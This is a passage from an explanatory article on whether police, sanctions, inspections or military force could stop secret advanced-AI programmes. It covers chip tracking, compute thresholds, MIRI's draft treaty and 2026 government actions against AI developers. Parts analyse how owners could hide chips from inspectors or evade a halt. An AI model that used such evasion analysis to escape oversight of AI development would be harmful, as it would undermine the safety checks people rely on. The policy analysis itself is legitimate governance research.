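# Could police or military force stop a secret advanced AI programme?

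## Secret AI programmes and the means states have to stop them

A covert AI project develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while its backers hide its existence, location or true purpose from those who would stop it. Such projects matter to the debate over whether states should halt some AI development, because a halt that bound only visible developers might let hidden ones take the lead. People who favour a halt worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. They think such systems could escape human control or give their owners overwhelming power. Governments can stop a company that works openly, but it is much less clear whether they could stop one that works in secret.

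No international halt is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what one might look like. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has the United States and China leading a coalition that bans large AI training runs, moves AI chips into monitored buildings and permits force as a last resort. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it likely that no large secret state-run AI facilities existed yet, but warned that this might change as governments took in what superintelligence would mean for them. Most of the cases below are therefore things a state or company could do but has not yet been caught doing.

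### Four kinds of covert project

A secret AI programme may run in a data centre that appears in no official record, or in a publicly known one whose work is kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of accounting for what known data centres are doing from the task of making sure there are no others. The research group Epoch AI notes in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers inside a data centre, even when they can see the building.

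Who runs a secret programme matters for enforcement because it determines who has the right to intervene. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. When considering police and military force, it helps to divide state projects into two cases.

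A state that has promised other states not to train AI beyond some limit may do so anyway, perhaps inside its military or intelligence services. The other parties then have a grievance, and possibly a treaty right to carry out inspections.

A government may also run a classified programme without ever having promised not to. Some American authors have argued or planned for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is a proposal for a heavily secured effort that would be tied from the start to operations that disrupt similar work by adversaries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The public might well know that such a project existed without knowing anything about its sites, progress or aims.

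A company may conceal work from regulators. Scher describes the established AI companies as generally law-abiding and highly competent at AI development, so presumably few would try this, but one that did would be good at developing AI.

Finally, there are non-state groups, such as ideologically driven researchers, a criminal organisation or a sect. Scher expects researchers with few resources to progress slowly, or through some new approach to AI, if they progress at all. That seems right for people who start from nothing, but a group that obtained a copy of an advanced model would start much further along.

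### What any such project needs

Developers train a modern AI system through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The finished model is essentially a file of those numbers. Scher names compute (the processing power used to train or run AI), algorithms and data as the three main drivers of progress. Developers also need electricity, cooling and skilled people.

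A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training measures the size of the run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues rate the chip at 989 trillion operations a second. Dividing the total number of operations by the combined speed of the chips gives the time a run takes.

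The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored building. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

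| H100-equivalents | Power for the site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 16 kilowatts | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | about 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 8 weeks |

These times assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed. In real training, chips reach perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so the true times are two to three times as long. The power figures are scaled from an estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A project that stayed within the 16-chip limit would need years to finish a run that the largest data centres could do in an afternoon. But the limit protects less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for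 a given level of ability fell about threefold each year.

Chips are the input that states can most easily control because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. Few firms can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

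Large numbers of chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. According to Epoch AI, one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot carry that heat away, so operators pipe liquid past the chips and install big cooling units outdoors. At the top of the range, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as Seattle, and building it takes about $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and around two years. A site that large would be hard to hide, but a small one would be easier.

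The people who could staff a secret programme are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based mainly on the contributor lists that companies publish with their models, and they think only hundreds of them really matter. This constraint may be loosening. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, so fewer people would have to keep the secret.

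A project that obtains a copy of a trained model's weights can skip most of this list. The file for a large model can run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access to it could copy it easily, as AI Frontiers notes in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The project would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than were used to train it.

### The tools of the state

A suspension order legally requires a named company or site, or a defined class of them, to stop AI work. A government can issue one to anyone under its jurisdiction and needs to know only whom to address. The United States issued a similar order on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying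 with a government order to pull its top AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). It did so the same day, but objected that the government had not specified its security concerns (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards.

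The episode shows how quickly an order can take effect when a company obeys the law. But this order only cut off access to two finished models. It left their weights in place, so Anthropic was able to restore access.

A search warrant lets police enter a building and seize computers and files. Police need a judge's approval to get one, and in most legal systems they must name a place and give grounds for suspicion. Scher thinks warrants could work well against forbidden research because researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments. He adds that the warrants would probably have to be international. Local police might be lenient with their own side and foreign police might overreach, so he suggests approval by an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

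Police can arrest a suspect only if they know who it is, have evidence of a crime, and can reach the person at home or in a country willing to extradite. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers*, 2026). If the charges are true, the servers are in China, where American police cannot seize them. Arrests may have a larger effect by deterring other people. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

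Export controls forbid selling chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers or countries. They can be used by states that control part of the supply chain, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Unlike the other tools, they can hamper a project that nobody has heard of, because officials need to know only the goods and the destination. They don't affect chips already delivered. The June order to Anthropic was an export control. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called this use of the power "unprecedented".

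Inspections send outside experts into a site. The inspected state has to admit them, so inspections depend on a treaty or on pressure, and a targeted inspection also needs a suspected address. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no member has ever used it. The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows the idea, giving the host 24 hours to admit inspectors and capping inspections at 20 a year in each country. It also requires the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. These are the two states most able to run a large secret project, and under the draft either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would keep inspectors out, but Baker and colleagues remark that inspectors can treat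 refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Sabotage is mostly the work of intelligence agencies and military cyber units acting against foreign projects. Besides the project's location, the attacker needs to know which machines and software it uses and have some way to reach them. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

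Only states with aircraft or missiles that can reach the target can carry out air strikes, and in practice they could use them only against other countries. The attacker needs the building's exact coordinates and good reason to believe that it houses the suspected programme. Scher and colleagues would allow strikes on AI hardware if there is credible evidence and, except in emergencies, other measures have failed. They would have the attacking state publicly identify its target. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The risk of a wider war would weigh on any decision to strike a nuclear-armed state, however good the intelligence.

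### Three steps that enforcement must complete

Whichever tool a state uses, it must learn that the project exists, find all of its sites, and stop the work before it produces a dangerous system. It must also account for every copy of the weights. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings that are reliable and that come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

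The chances of failure also compound, because every step has to succeed. For illustration, if each of the three steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole effort would succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The hardest step in stopping a secret programme tends to depend on who runs it. With a company, the hardest step is discovering the programme. The authorities already know the company's address, its directors and most of its data centres, but not that some of the computing inside is forbidden. Once an employee tells them, the rest is fairly ordinary police work, at least at domestic sites.

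A state that breaks an agreement may come under suspicion early, since its rivals will be watching for violations, but they will have difficulty locating the programme. No police force has authority inside a rival state. An American warrant has no force in Shenzhen, and the officers who could lawfully search a building there answer to the government under suspicion. Some methods, such as satellite imagery, need nobody's consent, but Wasil and colleagues class on-site inspections among those that need the suspected state's approval. If it refuses, its rivals are left with pressure, sabotage and bombing, and the last two are of little use without a precise target.

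The people in a country with the power to stop their government's own classified programme know that it exists and where it is, because they are running it. Police cannot easily raid it, because they answer to the same government and lack the security clearances, and the programme may be legal. A legislature could end it by cutting off the money, as could a court willing to examine it despite official secrecy, or the leaders could change their minds. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it, and points to a 1973 directive in which the director of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. That helps against officials who act without their leaders' knowledge, but does little when the leaders themselves want the programme. Foreign governments would have as much trouble locating the programme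 as they would a treaty-breaker's, and they would have no treaty to invoke.

The police have all the authority they need to act against a non-state group, and a small group can do little to resist a raid. It may be hard to detect, however, because it has few people and little equipment. Even a successful raid may not stop a group that is working from copied weights. Seizing every chip in the building would end its training runs, but the group would still have the model if a member had stored a copy elsewhere.

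## Why suspending known facilities leaves secret ones running

A suspension order is the quickest and cheapest of these tools, but a government has to address it to somebody. People who doubt that a halt would work build their main objection on this:

1. An order to stop AI work stops only those whom the government can name or whose sites it can find.
2. The government cannot name the people behind a covert project or find its sites.
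3. Therefore the order stops visible projects and leaves covert ones running.

The conclusion follows, and is almost true by definition, because a project the authorities could name and find would hardly be covert. But the premises are slightly oversimplified. A government can apply a law to a whole class of people, such as everyone who holds more than a certain number of AI chips. Such a law makes a hidden project's staff criminals, although it doesn't stop them until someone finds them. An order to a known company also reaches the managers of any covert project inside it, who then have to decide whether to defy it.

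The argument also doesn't establish how many hidden projects exist or how large they are. If there were none, suspending the known facilities would miss nothing. To make a case against a suspension, sceptics usually add two stronger claims, that it pushes chips and researchers into hiding and that it improves the position of those who cheat relative to those who comply.

### Where the argument comes from

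The argument predates today's AI industry. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorts strategies against global risks by how many people must cooperate. It dismisses strategies that need everyone's cooperation as unworkable, because a single defector or small group can defeat them. A ban on AI research that had to hold everywhere would be such a strategy.

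*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described an existing debate in which some authors wanted regulation to slow AI down and others replied that it would fail because jurisdictions compete. Some of these critics cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared AI with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large specialised equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so checking a ban would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines in every participating country. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, might become too strong for sanctions to matter. Shulman and Armstrong thought an agreement on AI would be harder to reach and enforce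 than one on nuclear weapons, but that states had more to gain from it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a government may be able to keep track of the leading project by watching only the few with the most resources. To prevent all unauthorised work, it would need much broader surveillance, since many small groups and individuals could make some progress. He thought AI research was especially hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer, but that it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI. Carrigan (2023), a British academic, reproduces the passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and finds it politically naive. One reason is that Bostrom assumes technology firms are not already bound up with the national security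 agencies; if they are, the officials best placed to notice a company's secret project may also be its customers.

In the LessWrong discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the economist James Miller shared a scenario from his book *Singularity Rising*. An American president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's AI programmes, but drops the idea because each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch while continuing the real one in secret. Another participant objected that surveillance would have to stop the most powerful governments from secretly building something that might eventually need only "a few programmers in a few rooms running code". Someone replying accepted the difficulty and mentioned lie detection as a possible remedy, but doubted that governments would put up with it.

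Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic at the time. Their 2015 survey of the field's proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, listed regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term.

Several of these early writers imagined advanced AI being built on a personal computer or by a team of twenty engineers, which has so far proved wrong for the most advanced systems. Training Grok 4 took roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which somebody had to manufacture, sell, house and power. The authorities can therefore count hardware, at least until better algorithms make small projects dangerous.

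### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, based on Epoch AI's data.

| Chips | Millions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, with no company named | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other untraced chips | 3.36 | 17% |
| Housed at sites that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 | 15% |

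The first three rows add up to the whole stock, allowing for rounding. The last row overlaps with them because it groups chips by location rather than owner.

If a government could send an order to every company on Epoch AI's list, and all of them obeyed, it would idle 78% of the chips. An order sent only to known street addresses would idle 15%. The difference of more than 12 million chips is little evidence of concealment, because Epoch AI set out to catalogue only large facilities and worked from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Most of the remaining chips with known owners are presumably in ordinary data centres that it never looked for. A government with legal power over the owners could demand the addresses.

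The 4.5 million untraced chips are not a secret stockpile. About 1.12 million are in China, where an American order could not reach them, but the Chinese government could probably find out who has them. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the world's stock. They offer that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

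That bound is not very comforting, because if the missing chips are about as powerful as an H100, a million would fill ten clusters the size of the one that trained Grok 4. But this is the most a hidden cluster could contain, and it would require one owner to hold nearly all the missing chips and run them together. It seems much more likely that most belong to many small buyers who never had a reason to announce their purchases.

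The figures also have errors in the other direction. A chip with a known owner on paper can be somewhere else. If the charges in the Californian smuggling case are true, anyone who traced those servers only as far as the Californian company would have placed them in the wrong country. And because the figures count hardware, they don't show forbidden work inside a known data centre.

### Would a halt push work into hiding?

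Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), the essay behind the LessWrong discussion, suggests that private developers might avoid a government takeover by staying underground or moving to a "safe haven" country. It argues that better surveillance will probably make hiding harder, and that other countries might prevent such moves, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad. No government has yet halted AI development in general, so these predictions about where developers would go are untested.

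A developer who moves to a country without a ban can work there openly, so the problem is that the halt covers too few countries, not that the work is hidden. Something similar happened with encryption. American export controls kept strong encryption out of much mass-market American software into the 1990s, and foreign firms openly sold products that filled the gap. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, holds that AI regulation would have to be global to succeed. It cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2010, partly for this reason, that the government should fund research rather than try to regulate AGI.

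The risk of owners hiding chips is greatest between the day a halt starts to look likely and the day inspectors count the chips. After the count, an owner cannot remove many from a building without leaving a gap in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the authorities track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. An owner determined to carry on would therefore move chips before the count, and even a small share would matter. One per cent of the 15.7 million traced chips is 157,000, more than it took to train Grok 4 if the chips are comparable. If governments debated a halt in public for two years before counting any chips, owners would have those two years to hide them.

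Most companies would still have little reason to do this. A cloud provider earns money by renting its chips to customers, which is hard to do in secret, and its auditors and lenders would want to know where several billion dollars' worth of equipment had gone.

Researchers are harder to count, but well-known ones cannot easily disappear, as Bostrom's remark about identifying them implies. If Scher's guess about the effect of criminal penalties is right, most of them would do something else. State programmes are the important exception, because their researchers would not have to hide from their own police, and a halt on private companies would put thousands of experienced people out of work just when a government wanted to hire them. The claim that a halt drives work underground therefore seems weak for companies but fairly plausible for governments.

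### Would a halt favour whoever cheats?

Suspending known facilities would improve a secret project's position relative to the leading companies. A hidden project that works at a tenth of their speed falls further behind every month, but it starts to catch up once they stop.

A halt would still delay the first dangerous system, as long as the hidden project starts behind the leading companies and works no faster than they did. Suppose the companies would reach superintelligence in *T* years without a halt, and the hidden project is *g* years of work behind them and proceeds at a fraction *f* of their speed. With a halt, the hidden project gets there in (*T* + *g*)/*f* years. If *T* is two years, *g* is one year and *f* is a tenth, the halt postpones superintelligence from two years to thirty. If the hidden project works at half the companies' speed, it takes six years. But the cheat would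 then reach superintelligence first, when without the halt the companies would have.

These numbers are invented, and all the quantities would change. A halt would probably lower *f*, because the hidden project could no longer use newly published methods or the latest commercial models. Stolen weights could cut *g* to zero. If AI systems took over the research, *f* might rise steeply.

Whether the delay is worth changing who builds advanced AI first depends on what one fears. In a footnote quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the philosopher David Chalmers recalls asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI from being created. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. On this reasoning, an American system would be risky for the United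 States, but a Chinese one would be far riskier.

That makes sense if the main danger is who owns the system. If the danger is that nobody could control it, ownership matters much less and the delay is worth more. Shulman and Armstrong noted that states might race anyway, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of coming first would go to one country. Each state may therefore accept a risk that the states would refuse if they decided together.

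Sceptics also point to the record of arms control. The same essay quotes Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change it wanted and was able to make. He later judged the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but said it too had restricted one use of known technology, not technological development. If Greenwood was right, governments mostly agree to give up things they can do without. A halt on superintelligence would then last among governments that truly feared it, while the others would be tempted to cheat.

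### What the suspensions of 2026 reached

Governments and campaigners tried several kinds of suspension in 2026. None targeted a hidden project, so they are not direct evidence of whether an order could stop one, but they show how much each kind depended on having a known target.

The June order to Anthropic took two models offline until 1 July, but it did not stop the company from training new ones and required nothing of any other developer.

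New York's pause on data centre construction blocks new buildings there, but it does not shut down existing data centres or apply elsewhere.

In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. A victory would matter a great deal because the defendants include most of the leading American developers. But such court orders mainly bind the parties to the case, so Chinese companies and any American company that had not been sued could continue.

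VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The officials were from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The Trump administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, which outsiders could not see. The discussions stayed secret for months, and it is unclear whether every laboratory complied.

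Two days after VandeHei's report, the NSA said it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause the research (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts may be compatible, since VandeHei attributes the request to the administration and not specifically to the NSA.

If VandeHei is right about the request, officials knew whom to ask because the companies had come forward. A company that kept similar results to itself might never have received a request. Compliance would also be hard to check from outside, because a laboratory that pauses one line of research keeps its chips running and its staff at work on other problems. Neither satellite images nor electricity bills would show whether it had paused. The pause may also have left out others capable of the same work. VandeHei reports a joint statement in which OpenAI and Anthropic said that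 their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which suggests that a third team could find them too.

But the same report also says that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. A government may therefore know a good deal about secret work inside companies it already watches, even if it knows nothing about a project elsewhere.

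### What a halt with gaps can still do

Supporters of a halt can accept all three numbered steps and still support it. They may want to hold back only the most advanced projects, which Bostrom thought much easier to monitor than all AI research. Those projects need the most chips, and most of the projects' owners are on Epoch AI's list. If governments stopped only the companies on that list, the largest known training runs would end, and smaller groups could no longer copy new methods and models from the leaders.

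A general ban would also change what the discovery of hidden chips proves. In most countries today, a company can lawfully buy 10,000 AI chips and keep their location secret from the public, so an investigator who found them would learn very little. Under the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, the same find would itself be evidence of a breach. Prosecutors would not have to show what the chips were computing, which is hard to establish from outside and easy to lie about. An electrician or landlord who noticed the racks would have a reason to report them.

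This is much more than a suspension order, as proponents of a halt generally know. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance argues for building an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably using it. Under that plan, much of the counting would come before any halt.

The possession rule helps only once someone has found the chips, and small facilities are much harder to find than large ones. The rule also applies only to the hardware that the ban defines. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and say that further research is needed to establish whether they could be used to violate the ban.

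Many of the first declarations would also be wrong. Owners would have to report the location of some 17 million chips at sites that Epoch AI has not identified, including those of small firms that may have kept poor records. For months, perhaps longer, inspectors would have trouble telling a careless owner from one hiding a cluster, and a government that wanted to cheat could blame bad bookkeeping for its missing chips.

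## The view that an agreement backed by force could stop hidden projects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, so one successful secret project could cause it even if everyone else held back. Its researchers want governments to look for hidden projects as well as stop the known companies, and to destroy the hidden projects if nothing else works.

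The first well-known statement of this view was Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME magazine. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs as algorithms improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

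Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, he said he meant conventional strikes, even if the target country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wanted the allies to announce this policy well in advance, because he blamed both world wars on countries failing to make clear what they would fight over. He admitted that bombing a country under a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, though he pointed to Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

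In Yudkowsky's example, intelligence agencies have already found the data centre. He mentioned tracking chip sales but otherwise wrote little about how to find one that its owners had hidden. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 covers this at length.

### How the agreement would work

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit on its territory, move it to a declared site and give the coalition a register of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them there. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing AI models, but nobody could move registered chips without 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval.

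Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the executive council could cap total production to prevent any country from stockpiling them.

The draft treats training runs differently according to their size:

| Training run | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Leaves it alone |
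| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Requires advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check the code and data |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Bans it |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Bans it |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The main ban begins slightly below the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a lower limit for older models because developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025 and published the weights of many. Governments can't recall those weights, but they might stop people from improving the models much.

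Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work operators had reported to check what the declared chips were doing. If the inspectors still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and auditors would work inside the former AI companies. In an example from MIRI's post on covert projects, published the day after the draft, OpenAI would become a product company that helps businesses use existing models, and a few American and Chinese auditors would make sure that it did nothing else. The post compares these auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear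 power plant.

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, due within five days. If the member was not satisfied, the council could order an inspection, call for sanctions or require the suspect to give up hardware. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, but the attacker could not annex territory or try to change the regime.

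This ladder is odd in that inspections need the council's unanimous approval, but any member with credible evidence may strike on its own authority, and the council reviews the strike afterwards. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States could not send inspectors but could claim a right under the treaty to bomb it. That might make a veto less tempting, but it also means that two nuclear powers could go from a procedural dispute to an attack in a few steps.

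### The chips that would slip through

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The post on covert projects guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows.

The bottom of that range is much less worrying than the top. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 19 months to match Grok 4's training run, while 500,000 would need about 12 days. But the range covers everyone's hidden chips combined, and one project would be unlikely to control them all. The estimate also dates from November 2025, and the world's stock of chips has grown since.

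MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to fall over time. Chips wear out, and their owners would struggle to replace them once monitors tracked every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would also keep finding chips that were already hidden. MIRI concedes that there are no good estimates of how fast chips fail.

A hidden programme could become more dangerous even as its chips fail, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Suppose that a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, so that a stock of 500,000 fell to about 300,000 in five years. If the computing needed kept falling threefold a year, in line with the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, those 300,000 chips could do what more than 70 million could have done at the start. At that failure rate, the danger would shrink only if algorithmic progress slowed to less than a tenth of its recent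 pace.

The post's author guesses that taking the 500 most important researchers off frontier work would slow progress in algorithms to perhaps a third of its current rate. In this example, the hidden chips would then become about 30% more useful each year. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10%, which is closer to what the plan needs, although progress may not slow in proportion to effort. The limit on hidden chips therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is the least developed part of the plan.

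### "Verification at gunpoint"

MIRI answers most doubts about verification by arguing that frightened governments would try much harder than governments do now. If leaders believed that superintelligence would probably kill everybody, they would spend billions of dollars on better monitoring and accept intrusive inspections at home. They would also give other countries an ultimatum: let us monitor your AI infrastructure, or we will do almost anything to stop you, including destroying it. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", meaning that a country would have to prove its innocence and that failure to do so would be grounds for force.

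The post distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops a forbidden act from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the gain. Punishment partly removes the need to find hidden projects, because a coalition could punish a government without knowing where its secret site was, starting with the data centres that everyone can see. A ruler with a hundred visible data centres and one secret one would have a lot to lose.

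Attacking a country's visible data centres as punishment would still leave the secret project running. A ruler who thought superintelligence was only months away might accept the loss, and the attack would be a reason to hurry.

Innocent countries would also have trouble, because a government can show inspectors every chip it knows about but can't prove that there are no others. If as many as 500,000 H100-equivalents went missing worldwide, some of them would presumably be in countries whose governments had tried to comply. A coalition that attacked whenever proof was lacking would sometimes attack the wrong country. The draft's standard of credible evidence is more cautious than the ultimatum, but it still requires somebody to find the hidden project.

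Iraq is a discouraging precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of 1998, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors, as an example of force used to support disarmament. Five years later, the United States invaded, partly on the grounds that Iraq had not accounted for its banned weapons, but it found no stockpiles.

### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

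Countries that never joined the agreement would not be bound by it. They could continue AI development openly, hire researchers who wanted to leave the coalition, or host work that a member wanted to keep off its own territory. A separate MIRI post on non-members proposes to make joining attractive by offering access to the coalition's computers and help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions, bans on their AI services and, most importantly, a block on new AI chips. The post argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

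Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and the coalition would pay other researchers to do safer work.

I​f all this failed, the coalition could attack, which is why MIRI has compared it to a defensive military alliance.

The post offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea is an awkward example because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, severe sanctions did not stop it from building the bomb. The post also sets the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's level of participation as the minimum to aim for. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside that treaty and have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this so far, but MIRI believes it would not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence,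 so by MIRI's own reasoning the agreement has to do considerably better than the treaty.

The best reason to think that an agreement backed by force might stop hidden projects is that advanced AI chips come from a handful of plants, all in countries the coalition would hope to include. North Korea, by contrast, could mine its own uranium and had decades to learn how to use it. But China is trying to build a complete chip supply chain of its own, so much of this advantage depends on China being a member.

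Criminals are a different case because no government represents them. A reader of the post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from running one. The reader noted that cartels have plenty of money, long experience of evading states and an interest in unusual weapons, and expected that many AI researchers would be willing to defect and that a ban would leave many idle chips for sale. The author called the problem "non-trivial" but replied that the chips would not be idle, because companies could still use them to run existing models. The author added that governments would crack down on smuggling and recruitment, and that few people have the necessary skills.

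That answer seems reasonable for now. A cartel can buy a chemist and a jungle laboratory, but training a frontier model takes a large team and a site that draws megawatts of power. The answer gets weaker as training requires fewer people and chips.

### Research that is hard to define and easy to do

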